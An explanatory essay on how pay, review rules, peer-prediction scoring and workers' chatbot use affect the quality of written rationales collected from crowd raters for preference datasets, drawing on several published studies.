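A rater with the energy to write down an objection may still leave it out if the work doesn't pay. Crowdsourcing projects often pay a fixed price per item, and organisers may have to guess how long a reason takes to write before anyone has written one.

### What ten cents buys

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, hired 178 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to judge whether short film reviews were positive or negative. One group gave only this label, a second received the correct label and highlighted the words that supported it, and a third did both the labeling and the highlighting. The researchers set the prices from rough guesses about the time needed, and report paying everyone at least $16 an hour. Adding highlights to a label paid an extra 10 cents, which covers about 22 seconds of work at $16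 an hour.

| Task | Price per review | Time that price covers at $16 an hour | Average time measured | Pay per hour at the measured time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | $0.25 | 56 seconds | 141 seconds | $6.40 |
| Highlights only | $0.30 | 68 seconds | 110 seconds | $9.79 |
| Label and highlights | $0.35 | 79 seconds | 263 seconds | $4.79 |

In practice, the highlights added about two minutes, more than five times as long as the pay covered. The measured times don't fit a $16 hourly minimum unless the timer kept running during breaks or the researchers topped up the pay. Breaks seem likely, since 141 seconds is a long time to decide whether someone liked a film. But breaks should lengthen all three averages, so they don't easily explain why both jobs together took so much longer. At $16 an hour, the measured time for both jobs would have cost $1.17 per review. The highlights would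 have made up 54 cents of that, close to the 44 cents per written rationale in *DesignPref*.

The highlights didn't make the labels more reliable either. Agreement on the label was 0.74 among workers who only labelled and 0.70 among those who also highlighted.

Estimates of the extra time range from two seconds for the experienced web-search workers and 9% for span feedback to a doubling in the older study of film reviews. Writing reasons probably adds little time when raters have to look for evidence anyway, but they seldom need to do that to judge tone.

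Collecting a complete set of reasons costs even more. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) had to gather new highlights for parts of three datasets in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets with highlighted rationales, because the original annotators had not necessarily marked all the evidence.

Joshi and colleagues also tested how much the paid annotation work improved training. They started with a model trained on 1,000 labelled reviews and found that 30 minutes of highlighting improved its results on new kinds of reviews about as much as 24 hours of extra labelling, though the extra labels had hardly begun to help by then. On one test, the model had to judge both a review and an altered version of it correctly. It did so 71.8% of the time at the start, 72.2% after half an hour of highlighting and 71.6% after a day of labelling. After 48 hours, labels alone reached 77.1% and labels with highlights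 78.7%, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. Labels with highlights covered about half as many new reviews, so the highlights roughly made up for the time they took.

### What an unchecked text box collects

CoS-E is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, with crowd workers' explanations of the correct answers. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) examined the explanations for the 1,221 questions in CoS-E's development set, which researchers use to check models during training. The sentence "Rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" was the explanation for 119 of the questions (9.7%), but it made sense for only one of them.

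The researchers suspect that the sentence was a default placeholder. Most of the other explanations weren't much better. Sun and colleagues sorted all of them by whether they added background knowledge and whether they revealed the answer.

| | Gives away the answer | Doesn't give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background knowledge | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| Adds none | 44.8% | 43.7% |

One worker, asked to explain why people like large houses, wrote "This word is most relevant". In a separate test, the researchers paired each of 100 explanations with a sentence that merely combined the question and its answer. They asked other workers which of the two they would use to explain the answer to someone who lacked the background knowledge. The workers chose neither in 92 cases.

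Low pay is an obvious possible explanation for these results, but a lack of checking would explain them just as well. A few lines of code that counted identical explanations would have found the repeated one about rivers.

A later project, ECQA, collected new explanations for the same questions more carefully, and asked workers to explain why each wrong option was wrong. In a comparison of 120 questions, 86% of ECQA's explanations added useful background, compared with 30% of CoS-E's. Requiring workers to explain every rejection also produced some strange reasons. For a question about where adults use glue sticks, one worker ruled out "classroom" and "at school" by writing that adults don't go to either.

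*From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) describes a dataset of 290,000 questions, collected under closer supervision, in which almost every rationale is unique. Workers looked at stills from films and wrote questions, answers and explanations of the answers. They received 22 cents for each set of three and reported earning $8 to $25 an hour, which implies roughly 30 to 100 seconds per set. Workers first had to pass a test that included a writing sample, which a researcher marked by hand. The same researcher reviewed the work every 48 hours, then hired the best workers to take over at 40 cents a review. They reviewed about one task in 50, so this feedback cost less than a cent per task.

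The software also required at least five words per rationale, a minimum that "This word is most relevant" would have met. The testing and feedback probably did more to improve the rationales, though there was no comparison group that worked without them. They were also hard on workers, who reported feeling "drained" by the standard the project expected.

### Whether anyone will use the work

Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tested whether people work harder when they know what the work is for. They hired 2,471 workers in the United States and India to mark the cells in medical images, which took about five minutes per image. The first image paid 10 cents, the next 9 cents, and so on down to 2 cents. The researchers randomly split the workers into three groups. They told the first group that it was helping cancer researchers find tumour cells, gave the second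 no purpose, and told the third that they would discard its work.

| | Helping cancer research | No purpose given | Work discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Average earnings per hour | $1.34 | $1.40 | $1.48 |

Workers who knew the purpose of the task accepted slightly lower earnings and were about 23% more likely to complete five or more images, but they weren't clearly more accurate. Workers who expected the researchers to throw their work away completed about as many images as workers who were told no purpose, but found about 7% fewer of the cells.

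These workers only clicked on cells, for a fraction of what a specialist rater earns now. If the result does carry over to written justifications, raters who suspect that nobody reads them will still fill in every box but put less effort into each one. They would often be right, since an ordinary reward model does not use the text. Projects that do use the reasons could show raters an answer that somebody revised because of their comments, which costs almost nothing.

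### How payment rules could favour some reasons

Pay may also affect which objections raters write down. No experiment seems to have tested this with preference data, so the following is inferred from the incentives.

Suppose a project pays 80 cents for a comparison with one written reason, and reading the two sourdough answers takes two minutes.

| Reason the rater gives for rejecting B | Time to find and write it | Pay per hour |
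|---|---|---|
| "B is longer." | 10 seconds | $22 |
| "B talks down to beginners, especially in the last sentence." | 40 seconds | $18 |
| A doubtful claim about yeast that the rater has to look up | 3 minutes | $10 |

All three raters produce the same label, but at a piece rate the one who checks a fact earns less than half as much per hour as the one who notices the length. This rewards objections that are quick to spot. Paying by the hour removes the incentive, but an hourly quota of comparisons restores it.

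The threat of rejection may affect which problems workers choose to write about. Projects on Mechanical Turk can reject work, and other projects can use a worker's approval rate to decide whom to admit. Sun and colleagues only accepted people with more than 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 99%, and their form warned that bad work could lead to rejection and a permanent block. Suppose reviewers reject 3% of complaints about tone, because they can't see the problem, and 0.5% of complaints about facts. A worker who always wrote about tone would drop to 97% and lose access to projects like this one. Workers who depend on the income would therefore have a reason to look for factual errors instead, or to phrase their complaints in the language of the guidelines.

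Hourly pay doesn't remove this second pressure. Community Alignment paid well by the hour but removed raters after two or more poor explanations. A split-ballot experiment that varied the payment and review rules could measure both effects.

### Paying raters for predicting one another

A project could instead pay more for better reasons, if it could recognise them without an answer key. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, get round this with peer prediction, a method from economics that pays people according to how well their report predicts somebody else's. Applied to preference data, it would work like this:

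1. Two raters explain the same choice without seeing each other's text.
2. A language model rewrites both explanations in a uniform style and strips out superficial content, so that nobody earns money just for writing like the other person.
3. A language model reads the first explanation and estimates how probable the second one is.
4. The first rater's score is log P(second explanation | first explanation), and the payment is α × score + β, where α and β are fixed amounts that the project chooses.
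5. The raters swap roles to work out the second payment.

Some commercial models don't provide probabilities. For those, Lu and colleagues break the second explanation into separate judgments, have the model rate from −3 to 3 how strongly the first explanation contradicts or supports each one, and add up the ratings.

In a much simplified example, raters of the sourdough pair can complain only about B's length or its tone, and each notices one of the two. The chance that the next rater noticed the length is 90% if the first rater noticed it too, but only 60% if the first noticed the tone, because one person's irritation is some evidence that others share it. The language model estimates these probabilities correctly. If the other rater is honest, α is 10 cents and β is 60 cents, the average payments are as follows:

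| Rater noticed | Rater writes about | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Length | 57 cents |
| Length | Tone | 54 cents |
| Tone | Tone | 53 cents |
| Tone | Length | 50 cents |

Each rater does best by telling the truth, because the logarithm makes the average score highest when the model's prediction matches the real chances, and only an honest report leads the model to that prediction. The proof for real text assumes that the language model predicts people's explanations accurately. Lu and colleagues call this a strong assumption, but show that if the model is only slightly wrong, raters can gain only slightly by lying or making less effort.

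In the example, the honest rater who noticed the tone earns 53 cents and the one who noticed the length earns 57, so the scheme pays people less for having an unusual reaction. Over thousands of comparisons, some of those raters might leave.

The other problem is that honesty pays only if other raters are honest too. If everyone writes about length regardless of what they noticed, each rater earns 59 cents, more than any honest rater. A rater who mentions tone instead earns 55 cents. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of peer prediction, in which uninformative reports can pay at least as well as truthful ones, and notes that later variants try to fix it. Guidelines that emphasise length could lead raters into this pattern even if they never agreed to it among themselves.

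A second version of the method gives the language model a summary of the item before it makes its prediction, so remarks that anyone could make from the summary earn little extra. In the sourdough case, if the summary mentioned B's length, "B is longer" would earn almost nothing, and the reward would shift towards less obvious complaints.

Lu and colleagues tested the scores on existing reviews of restaurants and of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Scores fell when they replaced a review with one of a different restaurant or paper, or deleted every other sentence. GPT-4's reviews of the papers scored lower than human ones, and GPT-3.5's scored lower still. The gap between human and machine-written reviews was larger in the version of the score that used each paper's abstract as a summary. But the human reviewers had written their texts years earlier, without knowing they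 would be scored, so the tests don't show how people behave when the score decides their pay.

People would presumably try to cheat. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) warns that when language models score peer reviews, invented comments may earn more than honest ones. Current chatbots are far better than GPT-4 was, and if one could predict what other raters would write, a rater could be paid for submitting its text. The method may suit AI models better than people. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to score models' answers.

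### Chatbots in the text box

Some workers already have chatbots write for them. In June 2023, for *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to summarise medical abstracts in about 100 words. They trained a program to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's, and estimated that a chatbot wrote 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries they received. The sample is small, but the workers' keystrokes fit the estimate. The program classed as human all five summaries that workers had typed from start to finish.

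Workers can earn more per hour by using a chatbot. The researchers expected a summary to take four minutes, which works out to $15 an hour, but someone who gets it from a chatbot in one minute makes $60 an hour. A justification is shorter than a summary, so a chatbot saves less time on each one, but a rater may write hundreds. Raters can also easily paste in the two answers and their choice, which is all a chatbot needs to produce a plausible reason. They have less incentive to use a chatbot for the choice itself, because that saves only a click.

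A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tried to discourage the practice in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. They gave a similar task to 720 people on Prolific, randomly assigned to nine sets of conditions. The table shows the estimated rate of chatbot use in each, with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Pasting disabled |
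|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Request to use "your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use chatbots | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with an obstacle cut chatbot use by over 40%, while a polite hint about using one's own words had no clear effect. Asking people afterwards doesn't reveal much. Strong evidence, such as impossibly fast completion or text pasted from ChatGPT's web page, showed that 31 workers had used a chatbot, but only 11 of them admitted it.

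The measures had drawbacks. Among the summaries that seemed to be written by humans, those by people who had received the direct request contained less of the essential information. Disabling paste also removes a useful clue to chatbot use. Of the summaries by workers who had copied text, 55% looked machine-written, compared with 9% of the rest.

Veselovsky and colleagues expected their figures to go out of date quickly. The obstacles to using chatbots are surely weaker now, because chatbots can read a photograph of the screen and browser tools can write directly into a text box.

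Chatbot text would tend to do better than human text on ordinary quality checks. The chatbots' summaries kept more of the abstracts' key terms than the human ones did (40% against 31%), but they were much more similar to one another. This combination is especially bad for rationales, because the text passes an audit but reveals nothing about the rater beyond the choice. Suppose one person in ten holds a particular objection and always writes it down. If 28% of people paste in a chatbot's reason instead, and the chatbot never raises that objection, the chance that a group of ten records it falls from 65% to 53%. Cutting chatbot use to 16% raises the chance only to 58%.

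Detection software is a poor basis for refusing to pay people. GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught six of ten ChatGPT summaries in the first study. Suppose a detector with the same catch rate also wrongly flags 5% of human text. In a set of 1,000 justifications, 160 of them written by chatbots, it would flag 96 chatbot texts and 42 human ones, so about three in ten accusations would be false. Raters who follow strict style rules may be wrongly flagged most often, because a rule such as a ban on the first person makes human writing more uniform. The researchers' own detector was about 99% accurate on test summaries, but they had trained it on human summaries of the same abstracts, written before ChatGPT existed, and a new preference dataset has no comparable human text to train on.

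Asking for fewer reasons and paying properly for each may be more effective. Given the time per reason that Joshi and colleagues measured, a budget of 10 cents per item would pay for a reason on every item at under $3 an hour, or on a random 18% of items at $16 an hour.
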